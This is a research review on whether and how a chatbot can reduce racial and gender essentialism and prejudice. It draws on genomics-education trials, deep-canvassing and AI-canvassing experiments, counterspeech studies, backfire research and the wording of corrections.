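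The second measure, which Donovan and colleagues call "racial bias", combined questions about genetic essentialism with questions about stereotypes. It measured beliefs rather than dislike. It fell by d = 0.48 after the week of classes and by d = 0.66 among the adults, but by only d = 0.20 among the 721 students. *Genomics Literacy Matters* (Donovan, Weindling and colleagues, 2021) reports that these students' scores on the essentialism questions alone fell by d = 0.39. The lesson probably changed how students explained racial differences more than it changed which stereotypes they held.

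The proposed mechanism is that people who learn how much the races overlap stop thinking of them as separate kinds, and then have less reason to attribute racial differences to genes. Changes in the B/(B + W) score accounted for 19% to 45% of the fall in the combined measure. When the researchers separated the two halves of the score, only beliefs about differences between races seemed to matter, and learning that members of one race vary a lot accounted for none of the fall. This analysis is correlational, though, and leaves more than half of the effect unexplained.

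At one school, 266 students answered the questions again three weeks later. Those who had taken the genetics lesson were still less biased than the climate group on the combined measure and saw less variation between races. Their average for perceived variation was 9 percentage points lower. The gap had been around 20 points across all five schools immediately after the lesson, so some of the learning had probably faded.

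### Who learns from the lesson

Before the lesson, the 721 students took a 28-question quiz on genetics and on variation in bees and flowers. The table shows what percentage agreed with genetic essentialism afterwards, meaning their average answer was above the midpoint of the scale. The percentages are calculated from the ratios that Donovan and colleagues report.

| Students | After the climate lesson | After the genetics lesson |
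|---|---|---|
| All | 21% | 15% |
| Higher quiz scores | 15% | 7% |
| Lower quiz scores | 31% | 29% |

The lesson halved agreement with essentialist claims among students who already knew some genetics and barely changed it among the rest, who were already twice as likely to be essentialists. Donovan and colleagues suggest that students who knew more could follow the text better and felt less threatened by it. They didn't measure general reading ability, which might also explain the difference.

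Students apparently needed both knowledge of genetics and someone to show them how it counts against essentialism. Quiz scores explained only 2.5% of the variation in essentialist belief among students who had the climate lesson, compared with 24% among those who had the genetics lesson. A person can understand inheritance well and still apply it wrongly, for example by assuming that because dog breeds differ a lot genetically, human races do too.

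### The 2024 trial

The largest test, by Donovan, Weindling and colleagues (2024) in *Humane genomics education can reduce racism*, involved 15 teachers and 1,063 students in ordinary classrooms in six American states. Half of each teacher's classes spent three weeks on basic genetics and then three weeks on what the researchers call humane genomics, and the other half took the units in the opposite order. The humane genomics unit covered the pattern of genetic variation within and between populations, the many genes and environmental factors that affect a complex trait, and the difficulty of separating genetic from environmental effects when races live in different environments.

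After the first three weeks, classes that took the humane unit scored 0.24 lower on the essentialism scale than classes that took basic genetics, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.31. The humane-unit classes also knew more genomics and attributed complex traits less to genes and more to the environment. The same differences appeared when the classes swapped units.

Students also became more likely to see race as a social category, although the unit never used the term "social construction" or taught the arguments for it. The unit had no effect on whether students believed that race, and therefore racism, no longer matters, although one might worry that students who stop believing in racial essences will draw that conclusion.

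Donovan and colleagues estimate that a teacher would have to teach 14 students for one to change their mind about genetic essentialism, or about two in a class of 30. The plausible range is 8 to 131, so the true effect could be much smaller. Each teacher had received 40 hours of training. Teaching basic genetics did not increase essentialism in this trial, but the researchers had asked teachers not to mention racial differences when covering diseases such as sickle cell anaemia.

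Another trial, with 1,001 University of California undergraduates, used 60-minute online lessons, each covering a different mix of the three topics. Essentialist belief fell again, and the lessons on how variation is distributed seemed to account for most of the drop. *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience* advises teaching students about gene–environment interactions and complex causes. These are worth teaching, but the trial suggests they may not weaken essentialism much unless students also learn how little the races differ.

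### An article, a DNA test and some history

A chatbot's reply is more like a short article than three weeks of classes. Schmalor, Cheung and Heine (2021), in *Exploring people's thoughts about the causes of ethnic stereotypes*, tested short articles on 425 Americans and then on another 1,238. Participants read about how scientists can estimate a person's ancestry from their genes, how human genomes are unusually alike, or how to decorate a home. They then saw statements such as "the Dutch are taller than people from most other countries" and estimated how much genes were responsible for each. The table shows the average estimates for statements participants thought were accurate.

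| Article | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Genes reveal ancestry | 47.6% | 43.5% |
| Human genomes are alike | 40.7% | 38.6% |
| Home decoration | 47.5% | 38.9% |

Readers of the similarity article attributed less to genes than readers of the ancestry article in both studies. In the first study they also differed from people who had read about home decoration, but in the second they did not. The second study's result could mean that the ancestry article strengthened genetic explanations and the similarity article did nothing. Schmalor and colleagues suggest that the second study's longer list, which had more negative stereotypes, may have changed how the decoration group answered. The articles did not change how accurate people thought the stereotypes were in either study, nor did they change warmth towards the groups, which the second study also measured.

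Learning about one's own DNA didn't weaken essentialist beliefs on average. Roth, Yaylacı and colleagues (2020), in *Do genetic ancestry tests increase racial essentialism?*, studied 802 White Americans and gave about half of them commercial ancestry tests. About eight months after they received their results, their average essentialism score had gone from 0.469 to 0.463, while the untested group's had gone from 0.468 to 0.473. Neither change was statistically significant. Of the people tested, 61% learned of non-European ancestry they hadn't known about, but this made no detectable difference to their beliefs.

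The average may combine two opposite effects. Scores fell by 0.040 among tested people who knew the most genetics and rose by 0.058 among those who knew the least. The fall is fairly reliable, but the rise comes from only 21 people and disappeared when the researchers combined them with the next-least knowledgeable group. The researchers measured knowledge with only two questions, one about which cells contain DNA and one about how many genes we share with mice. People who knew the answers may have differed in other ways, such as being more open to new ideas. Still, the split resembles the one among the high-school students, which makes it more believable.

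Teaching the history of race, instead of its genetics, had a larger immediate effect. *Challenging Race-Based Medicine Through Historical Education About the Social Construction of Race* (Skinner-Dorkenoo, Rogbeer and colleagues, 2023) involved 356 students at a university in the south-eastern United States. Pairs of students read about how Americans created and kept changing racial categories, including the "one-drop rule", which counted anyone with a known African ancestor as Black. The pairs discussed this history over Zoom, then read about a biracial boy whose doctors denied him treatment after classing him as Black and adjusting his results for race.

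On a scale from 1 to 7, these students scored 2.87 for biological essentialism, compared with 3.61 for students who went straight to the questions, a difference of about d = 0.56. This probably overstates the effect of the history itself, because the comparison group did nothing first, everyone answered immediately, and the boy's story may have contributed. The assignment wasn't fully random either, since students whose partners didn't show up always went into the comparison group. But Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Tawa, in which a ten-minute video on the biology and history of race reduced essentialism more than a video about stereotyping did.

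The history of racial categories doesn't fully answer the message about race and IQ, because a user can accept that governments drew the boundaries of "Black" for political reasons and still think that people with more African ancestry are born less intelligent on average.

### Can the same approach work for sex?

Textbooks seem to encourage essentialism about sex too. In the talk *Are high schools teaching an essentialist construal of gender?*, Donovan presented a randomised trial in which students became more essentialist about gender after reading passages from biology textbooks.

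The lesson on race doesn't transfer easily to sex. Its central point is that races are not genetically separate, whereas nearly all men have a Y chromosome and nearly all women don't. A lesson that seems to deny this will meet resistance, some of it from biologists. *Science, essentialism and the sex binary* (2024), a post on Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, attacked a paper on sex in textbooks that appeared in *Science* alongside the 2024 trial. The post called the paper ideologically motivated, and its main objection was that the paper denied the sex binary. A chatbot can avoid this argument by accepting the chromosomal difference and pointing out that it doesn't show why more men than women become engineers.

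Recent work has not settled whether such a reply would change anyone's mind. *Gender difference in self-reported empathy* (2025) gave people articles for or against gender essentialism, but its aim was to see how empathetic they then said they were. Casper, Hylton and Garrity (2026), in *Centering Biodiversity*, studied how a revised university course changed what students knew about the biology of sex, which is different from whether they think men and women have different natures. Searches found no 2025 or 2026 replication of the lessons on race.

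The anti-essentialist article in the empathy experiment contained the argument that the environment must matter more because men and women are 99.9% genetically similar. That doesn't follow, because 0.1% of three billion letters of DNA is three million differences, and a few of them could matter a lot. A chatbot that uses the same argument about race will be easy to refute.

### How much to trust the results

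Most of the evidence comes from one research team, which also designed the lessons. The *Humane Genetics Curriculum* describes its materials as "clinically proven", which is a strong claim given that the lessons may change only two students' minds per class. Other teams' experiments had more mixed results, though they tested different and mostly shorter materials. All the trials took place largely or entirely in North America, and most participants were students.

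The trials also relied on what people said. Students who have just had a lesson on the flaws of racial essentialism know which answer their teacher would like. Donovan's team checked for this in the 2024 trial with a list experiment like the one by Morning and colleagues, and found no sign that students were hiding essentialist views. But they ran it before the teaching started, so it can't rule out that the lessons taught some students what to say. The 2024 paper's title refers to reducing racism, but the trial measured beliefs, and none of these trials observed behavior such as whom students sat with at lunch.

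Political resistance affects both who takes part in the studies and who would ever see the lessons. For the 2019 trial in high schools, the team tried to recruit twice as many schools, especially poorer, more diverse or more conservative ones, but the district offices refused. One official objected to the aim of assessing bias based on racial stereotypes. The schools that agreed may have been unusually receptive. Among the California undergraduates, the lesson worked about equally well regardless of the students' cultural values, which correlate closely with political ideology. That is encouraging, but students who chose a Californian university may be easier to persuade than regular readers of race-science forums.

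### What fits in a short reply

The most useful part of these lessons for a chatbot is probably the comparison between what essentialism predicts and what geneticists find. It could write: "If races were separate kinds of people, you'd expect each to have its own set of genes. In fact, the common variants mostly turn up in every large population, but more often in some than in others." It could add that people tend to guess that over a third of human genetic variation lies between races, when the real figure is around 5%. The word "common" is needed because, although the lessons told students that 92% of variants occur in at least two groups, most variants in complete genomes are rare, and many of those occur in only one region.

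This addresses the belief that races are separate kinds, but not the user's inference from test scores, so the reply also needs to address causes. Donovan and colleagues repeat an example from Feldman and Lewontin that can be given in two sentences and requires no genetics. It makes the same point as the two plots of seed. Skin colour is highly heritable among white New Yorkers, but those who spend the winter in Florida come back darker than those who stay at home, and genes have nothing to do with that difference.

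Some parts of the lesson would not work in a chat. For example, it taught students that people with a racially biased agenda spread misinformation about genes, and a user who has just repeated such a claim could easily take that as an accusation. No one has tested whether a few sentences can have the same effect as 45 minutes of charts and exercises, and the mixed results of the similarity article suggest that a few sentences would have only a small effect.

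The reply also has to work for people who know little genetics, since they are more likely to hold the belief and the computer lesson did not work for them. It should avoid words such as "allele" and can explain what a gene variant is if the user seems confused. The computer lesson gave every student the same text, but a chatbot can ask what the user thinks the IQ data show and start from there.

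## Do listening and personal stories work better than facts?

Correcting what people believe about a group doesn't always make them like the group more. In the antisemitism trial, the debunking dialogue lowered belief in conspiracy theories about Jews, but average warmth towards Jews barely changed. Campaigners have developed another way to reduce prejudice, called deep canvassing, in which they listen without judging and exchange personal stories. It changes attitudes a little, sometimes for months. The main experiments on deep canvassing measured prejudice and support for policies, not essentialist beliefs.

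### What canvassers do

In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested the method in Miami, soon after the county passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Canvassers knocked on doors unannounced, asked voters what they thought of the law and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to compare it with what transgender people go through. The conversations lasted about ten minutes and ended with voters saying whether they had changed their minds.

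These voters rated transgender people about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale of warmth than voters who had talked about recycling, and they were still more accepting three months later. They gave the ratings in what looked like an unrelated online survey with dozens of other questions, so they had little reason to give answers that would please the canvassers. The result also restored some confidence in the method after *Science* retracted a paper by LaCour and Green on similar canvassing about same-sex marriage.

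Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe a later version about unauthorised immigrants:

1. The canvasser asked for the voter's opinion on an immigration policy and what they saw as the considerations on each side.
2. The canvasser told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were one, and asked about the voter's own experience of immigrants.
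3. The canvasser asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion that they badly needed.
4. The canvasser asked questions that encouraged the voter to draw their own conclusions from the stories.
5. The canvasser addressed common misconceptions and explained why they supported policies that help immigrants.
6. The canvasser asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and why.

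Canvassers showed interest in the voter's views and did not criticise even hostile remarks. The theory is that people resist persuasion partly because changing their mind means admitting they were wrong. Arguments are also easy to answer. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs, but a story about someone's neighbour gives the voter less to dispute.

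### What happened without the stories

Kalla and Broockman's first experiment took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections and reached 2,374 voters. One group had the full conversation. A second had the same conversation without the stories, so it resembled an ordinary political canvass, with arguments and answers to misconceptions. A third had a brief chat about something else.

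The table shows the results of this experiment, the Miami study, and two later experiments on attitudes to transgender people. The effect sizes combine measures of prejudice and support for policies, averaged over all the follow-up surveys.

| Subject | Content besides arguments | Effect on everyone reached (d) | Effect on those who began the conversation (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | Personal stories and stories on video | 0.16 | 0.22 |
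| Immigrants | Personal stories | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigrants | None | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.03 |
| Transgender people | Personal stories and stories on video | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people | Stories on video only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, by phone | Personal stories | 0.04 | 0.08 |

An effect of 0.08 is small, and would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. But the full conversation about immigrants still had an effect three to six months later, while arguments alone had no detectable effect at any point. On prejudice alone, the gap between the two versions averaged d = 0.05, and by the last survey it was too small to distinguish from zero.

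The version without stories was also shorter, at about 5 minutes compared with 11. Kalla and Broockman doubt that this explains the difference, because longer conversations were no more effective in their second experiment.

The experiment doesn't show that facts are ineffective. The canvassers used prepared talking points, whereas the models in the debunking trials responded to each person's own reasons. The surveys also measured voters' feelings and policy views, not whether they had given up any misconceptions. A voter could have learned that a claim about immigrants was false and still opposed giving them legal status.

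### The story matters more than the listening

Deep canvassing combines stories with patient listening, and *Listen for a change?* reports an experiment that tested their effects separately. Trained canvassers had ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened non-judgmentally.

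The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effects were still there five weeks later. Listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about the subject, but it didn't make the story more effective.

Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, compared different uses of stories and found the strongest evidence for hearing about the experiences of someone in the group. This fits the table, where stories on video did as well as video and personal stories together. Asking voters to recall their own hardships may therefore matter less than it seemed to in Miami.

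Good listening might still matter outside an experiment, because it could keep someone in a conversation they would otherwise leave. The study couldn't test this, since its participants had already agreed to talk.

This finding is slightly awkward to apply to a chatbot, which can easily listen politely but has no immigrant neighbour to talk about. It can retell a published account and cite the source. If it invents a friend, or presents a made-up immigrant as real, it is deceiving the user, even if the purpose is kind.

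### When a chatbot does the canvassing

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk to a model about either immigration or their smartphone preferences. The two conversations had the same structure, so the comparison rules out the effect of having a pleasant chat.

Immediately after the immigration conversation, prejudice against undocumented immigrants was lower (d = 0.12) and support for policies that help them was higher (d = 0.14). Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale. These effects are about as small as the human canvassers' effects, but a model can have thousands of such conversations at once.

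The researchers looked at which parts of the transcripts predicted a change. The best predictor was a sequence in which the model asked about the person's experience with immigration, the person said they had none, and the model told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that contained only information did not predict a change. This is weaker evidence than an experiment on the stories themselves, because people who readily admit having no experience with immigration may be more open to persuasion anyway. The trial also had no group that received only facts.

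The trial by Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. Models told to use deep canvassing changed people's opinions less than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and models told to focus on facts changed them most. But the trial measured agreement with political statements, not prejudice. Many political issues don't concern a disliked group, so there may have been no obvious person to tell a story about. A model that uses its turns to tell stories also has less room for facts.

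### The transgender-rights trial

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, combined the style of deep canvassing with arguments chosen to suit each person's moral values. In their November 2024 trial, 2,877 Americans first filled in a questionnaire about how much they cared about fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and preventing harm. Half then had about six exchanges with GPT-4o, which was instructed to increase their support for transgender rights by appealing to the values they rated highest. The other half had no conversation.

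Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to the model rated transgender people 4 to 5 points more warmly on a 100-point scale. They also agreed more with statements about equal rights, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and said they were more willing to do things such as sign a petition, by about 0.25 standard deviations. A week later, the differences were mostly smaller, and few remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for people dropping out and for testing several outcomes.

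Even the immediate result is less certain than it looks, because 12.2% of the people assigned to the conversation dropped out in the first round, compared with 1.5% of the others. If the people who most disliked the conversation left, the average among those who stayed would rise without anyone changing their mind. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who had left, only the effect on willingness to act stayed above zero. The comparison group did nothing, so the trial can't show whether a list of facts would have worked as well.

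The model also didn't tailor its arguments closely. It emphasised fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the person valued, and in 16% it used neither of the person's top two values as a main theme. People whose values it did match warmed more in the short term, but the researchers didn't randomise the matching. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the individual in several ways, which added only about 0.4 points of persuasion on average. Tailoring arguments to someone's moral profile is probably much less useful than answering the reason they have just given.

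Another problem is that, in one sample conversation, the model refers to "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", as if it were a fellow citizen with convictions of its own. A user who notices this may reasonably wonder what else it said for effect.

### Listening while disagreeing

A chatbot can listen and argue in the same conversation. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested this in two experiments with 1,035 American adults. One chatbot argued firmly and directly against participants' views on a divisive subject they felt strongly about, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. Another also argued against them, but acknowledged their position and asked questions. A third talked about something non-political.

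Both chatbots that argued made people's views less extreme. The one that listened also made participants feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them, more willing to admit they might be wrong, and more willing to have another such conversation.

These were feelings about political opponents, and beliefs about what a race or sex is like by nature may not change in the same way. But a user who becomes more willing to admit they might be wrong is surely easier to correct.

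Information can also make people feel warmer toward another group. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Democrats talk to a chatbot that played a typical Republican and explained its views on the environment. These Democrats then rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for those who had debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. In a related study, participants who learned more about the other party's real opinions also warmed to it more. Content analysis suggested that these chatbots differed from the comparison chatbots more in the information they gave than in their friendliness.

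In another experiment, most of the added warmth was gone within a week. The method could also do harm if someone adapted it to race or religion. The chatbot's views were more extreme than those of real Republicans, and it helped only because Democrats' guesses about those views were even further off. A chatbot that plays "a typical Muslim" would also tend to caricature, and would suggest that Muslims are alike enough for one character to represent them all.

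### Does behaviour change?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys, but Lira Luttges and colleagues offered participants a real choice between talking to a member of the other party for three minutes and spending the time thinking about their own death. Minutes after a chat with a chatbot that played the other side, 67% chose the conversation, modestly more than the 61% of the comparison group who did.

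Foote, Kumar and colleagues (*Taming toxic talk*, 2026) followed people for longer and outside a survey. They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit forums and invited people whose comments the moderators had removed and a computer program had rated as toxic, meaning rude, insulting or threatening. The 893 people who agreed to take part were unpaid. Some were randomly assigned to have no conversation, and the others each heard from one of several chatbots.

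The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. One told stories to show what was wrong with it, another cited the forum's rules, and a third had no particular style. Many users found them condescending. Hostility appeared in 29% of conversations and self-reflection in 12%. The researchers then tried a more casual chatbot that began with a broader question, such as whether the person had ever done something online that they weren't proud of. Hostility fell to 11% and self-reflection rose to 34%. Some of this improvement may be due to a change in the invitation. 9% of people accepted the new one, compared with 20% before, so the later participants may have been more cooperative to begin with.

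Many of the conversations were thoughtful. Some users thanked the chatbot or asked it for advice, and one promised to spread less toxicity. But over the four weeks after their comment was removed, people assigned to a chatbot were not significantly less toxic than those left alone, and were about as likely to have further comments removed. Users who had reflected on their behaviour did not improve more than the rest.

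Foote and colleagues suggest that some people gave the chatbot the answers they thought were expected, and that others were sincere but didn't follow through. If the trial had counted only thoughtful replies, the chatbots would have appeared to succeed. People with a history of more toxic comments were also more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so the best conversations were probably with people who seldom wrote such comments and had little room to improve. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models might do better.

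The storytelling chatbot's poor reception doesn't necessarily contradict the canvassing results. A canvasser tells a story to help the voter get to know someone, whereas this chatbot's story was meant to show users that they had behaved badly.

### Replies to hateful posts

Counterspeech means answering a hateful post instead of deleting it. In 2021, Dominik Hangartner and others published a field experiment with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Each user received a reply encouraging empathy with the people they had attacked, a joke, a warning about the consequences of such posts, or no reply.

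The empathetic replies led more people to delete the post and reduced new xenophobic posts over the next four weeks. Jokes and warnings had no consistent effect. People who received the empathetic message posted about a third fewer racist or xenophobic comments than the comparison group, according to Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*. That reduction was only 0.1 standard deviations, probably because some users post such comments far more often than others, which makes the standard deviation large.

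A follow-up by Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, involved the senders of 2,102 xenophobic messages. Replies that asked senders to take a minority's perspective again reduced later xenophobic posts, while simple disapproval had weaker effects. Much like the canvassers in Miami, the most promising version asked senders to compare their behaviour with times when others had attacked them online.

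AI-written replies have done worse. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, studied 2,664 people who had posted hateful content on X (formerly Twitter). Some received standard messages written by people, and others received replies that the model Llama 3 had tailored to their post. Each kind had an empathetic version and a version that warned of consequences. The researchers tracked for two weeks whether people deleted the post and how hateful their later posts were.

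The standard warnings reduced hate speech, but the tailored AI replies did not and may have made some people's behaviour worse. The result for warnings conflicts with the earlier finding that they don't work, and I can't see anything in the two designs that clearly explains the difference. The AI replies may have failed because users recognised them as machine-written, or found it intrusive for a stranger to discuss their post at length. Neither problem applies in the same way to someone who has chosen to open a chatbot. A warning about damage to their reputation would also make little sense in a private conversation.

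Other studies of AI counterspeech look more favourable because they measured different outcomes. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) examines how people judge the quality of replies rather than what the recipients do next. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 AI-written replies under Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. Engagement fell by over 20% on tweets with at least ten views. That could limit how far hatred spreads, but it doesn't show whether the people who wrote the tweets changed.

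### Facts and stories on the same outcome

No trial has given some participants a factual correction and others a personal story about the same human group, then measured essentialist belief, prejudice and behaviour in both. The available comparisons are less direct, and whether listening and personal stories work better than facts depends on what the researchers measured.

The evidence favors facts for correcting false beliefs and slightly favors stories for reducing prejudice. Debunking dialogues lost about two-thirds of their effect when the model had to rely on analogies and appeals to feeling. Stories reduced prejudice in the canvassing experiments. Facts did little to raise average warmth in the antisemitism trial, but most participants there had little dislike to reduce.

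There is almost no evidence on whether listening and personal stories change behaviour more than facts do, because the counterspeech experiments tested empathy, humour, disapproval and warnings, but not evidence. The closest study is *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter. Plainly stated opinions without insults, even if they weren't factual, were followed by the least hate. The study was observational, so people may have chosen to reply this way in discussions that were already calmer.

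A story would also be an odd answer to the message about race and IQ. If a chatbot describes a brilliant physicist from the group, the user can admire her and still think the group's average is low by nature. They may even see her as an exception that supports their view. If the chatbot presents her as typical, it too is generalising about the group, from a single case.

Listening is easier to combine with evidence, because a model needs to know the user's reasons before it can answer them. It could ask, "Which IQ data did you have in mind?" The question shows interest, and the answer lets the model know whether to discuss national averages, adoption studies or heritability. But the typical Reddit conversation lasted only three messages on each side, and many chatbot users will leave sooner. If the model's first reply only asks a question, the user may never see the evidence, so the model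 should probably give its main point and ask the question in the same message.

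## Can a correction strengthen the belief, and how should it be worded?

A correction that gives evidence very rarely makes people believe a false claim more. Its wording can still mislead them, especially when the claim is essentialist, because even a sincere denial can leave people thinking that a group's nature explains what its members do.

### Do corrections backfire?

A backfire effect occurs when an attempt to correct a belief strengthens it. The idea became famous through Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In 2005, the two political scientists had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. One version also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such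 weapons and hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

Among conservatives, 32% agreed after reading the article without the correction, compared with 64% after reading it with the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was lower with the correction (13%) than without it (22%). Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people think up arguments against unwelcome information, and that those who think up enough of them can end up surer of their belief than before.

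Only 33 of the students were conservatives, so the gap would have closed if a few of them had answered differently. When the researchers ran a simplified version the following spring, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed. They found a backfire in two of their five experiments.

Larger studies then failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where a backfire seemed most likely, but none of the corrections backfired. Nyhan, one of the two researchers who discovered the effect, calls it extremely rare in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) and complains that journalists exaggerated the original finding.

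Some of the reported backfires were probably noise. *Searching for the backfire effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviews the research and examines problems of measurement and design. A follow-up, *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022), links backfires to questions that people answer inconsistently. If someone rates their belief in a claim at 4 one day and 6 the next for no particular reason, and reads a correction in between, the correction will seem to have strengthened the belief.

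People who distrust the source of a correction may be an exception. In one experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, participants had reason to be sceptical of a correction about the cause of a government deficit. One participant reasoned that since "they" said a sports arena wasn't the cause, it probably was. After the correction, participants relied more on the false explanation in their written answers, but not on rating scales. A chatbot that only says "that's false" gives a distrustful user no reason to reject the claim beyond the chatbot's word.

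These studies measured factual beliefs, mostly about politics and the news, not essentialism. Lessons that named races when covering genetic diseases did make students more essentialist, but those lessons weren't designed as corrections.

A correction is more likely to work at first and then wear off than to strengthen the belief. Nyhan gives the example of Barack Obama's birth certificate. After Obama released the full version in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had returned to its earlier level. People had gone back to hearing trusted politicians and commentators say otherwise. Someone who reads race-science forums every day is in a similar position, so one good reply from a chatbot may not have much effect a year later.

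### Is it safe to repeat the claim?

People tend to find a statement more believable when they have heard it before. Psychologists therefore worried that a correction would make a false claim more familiar, and that people would later remember the claim but forget that it was false. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces much of the concern to an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, who gave people a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, participants misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts. Experts later advised educators and journalists to repeat misinformation as little as possible.

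Later research has mostly removed this worry. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a 2017 experiment in which a list of vaccine myths and facts had backfired. The researchers added a version that listed only the myths, labelled as myths, because a correction with so little to remember should be especially likely to backfire. They also used several questions for each outcome, since single questions tend to be unreliable. They failed to reproduce the backfire. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* now advises readers not to hold back a correction for fear of strengthening the false belief.

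Repeating the false claim in a correction can even help. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025), Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues showed Americans true and false headlines on unfamiliar subjects, such as which state receives the most federal money. Participants then saw one of three kinds of correction for each of 18 false headlines. The correction either repeated the false detail and labelled it false, gave only the true detail, or gave the labelled false detail followed by the true one. Participants rated the headlines' accuracy before the corrections, immediately afterwards, and either a week later (351 people) or a month later (369 people).

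All three kinds of correction lowered belief, and a month later belief was still lower than for uncorrected headlines. Corrections that gave both the true and the false detail worked best after a week and after a month. Those that gave only the true detail, as the old advice recommends, worked worst immediately and after a week, but after a month they did about as well as those that repeated only the false detail.

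Memory seems to explain much of the difference. People remembered corrections with both details best, and their beliefs stayed low when they remembered the correction. When they forgot it, belief in some headlines rose above its starting level, mainly after corrections that gave only the true detail. This rise is less certain evidence because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to forget. The corrections with both details also stayed on screen twice as long as the others, which may explain part of their advantage. But *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, another 2025 study, also supports reminding people of the false claim.

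A user who writes "some races are just born smarter" already knows the claim, so a chatbot that repeats it isn't spreading it to anyone new. The reply can state the claim, say that it's wrong, and give the user something true to remember in its place.

A fact-check may also change what people think others believe. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 606 people in the United States, France and South Africa. Before the 2024 Olympics, participants saw fact-checks of three false claims, including one about dyeing the Seine blue. About three weeks later, they judged those claims and three new false ones.

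When participants had seen a claim debunked, they thought about 56 in 100 of their fellow citizens would accept it, compared with 54 for a new claim. The difference is small, and it was clear only among the Americans. Still, there is no downside to a chatbot leaving out "many people believe this", since the phrase might reassure users that many others agree with them.

The fact-checks didn't backfire, but on average they had hardly any lasting benefit. On a scale from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate), participants rated the debunked claims 3.86 and new false claims 3.79. Confirming true statements worked much better. Participants rated true statements they had seen confirmed 2.20 and new ones 3.40.

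If people remember confirmations better than corrections, a user whose chatbot starts by confirming that racial gaps in test scores exist might later recall only that "even the AI said the gap is real". The chatbot should still admit that there is a gap, but it can make the point about causes in the same sentence. That might make the user less likely to remember one without the other, though nobody has tested whether it helps.

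### How "just as good" can imply "not quite as good"

Correcting an essentialist claim can preserve the assumptions behind it, a risk that most false claims don't carry. Suppose someone says that girls are bad at maths, and a teacher answers, "Girls are just as good as boys at maths." The answer contradicts the claim but still compares two kinds of children and makes boys the standard.

*Zebras are like horses* sounds more natural than *horses are like zebras* because people usually put the more typical or prominent thing second. When a sentence compares two groups' ability, the group named second seems to be the one known for being good. Listeners may then assume that its members are naturally gifted and that the other group has to work to keep up.

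In *"Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math" Implies That Boys Are Probably Better* (Chestnut and Markman, 2018), 512 American adults read a summary of a real study that found no gender gap in about seven million students' scores on school maths tests. The summary described the result in one of four ways. Another 128 people read nothing. Participants then had to say either which sex is naturally more skilled at maths or which has to work harder to be good at it. The table combines the two questions by counting "girls have to work harder" as an answer in favour of boys.

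| What participants read | Share who attributed more natural ability to boys |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| "Girls do as well as boys at math" | 71% |
| "Girls and boys do equally well at math" | 52% |
| "Boys and girls do equally well at math" | 53% |
| "Boys do as well as girls at math" | 32% |

Participants had to choose one sex, so a group with no bias should split about evenly. The sentences with "equally" brought them close to that. The usual reassurance about girls didn't reduce the bias, although it summarised the same evidence. It didn't clearly backfire either, since the rise from 67% to 71% choosing boys could easily be chance. Reversing the sentence led most participants to say that girls are the naturally gifted ones, which is just as essentialist.

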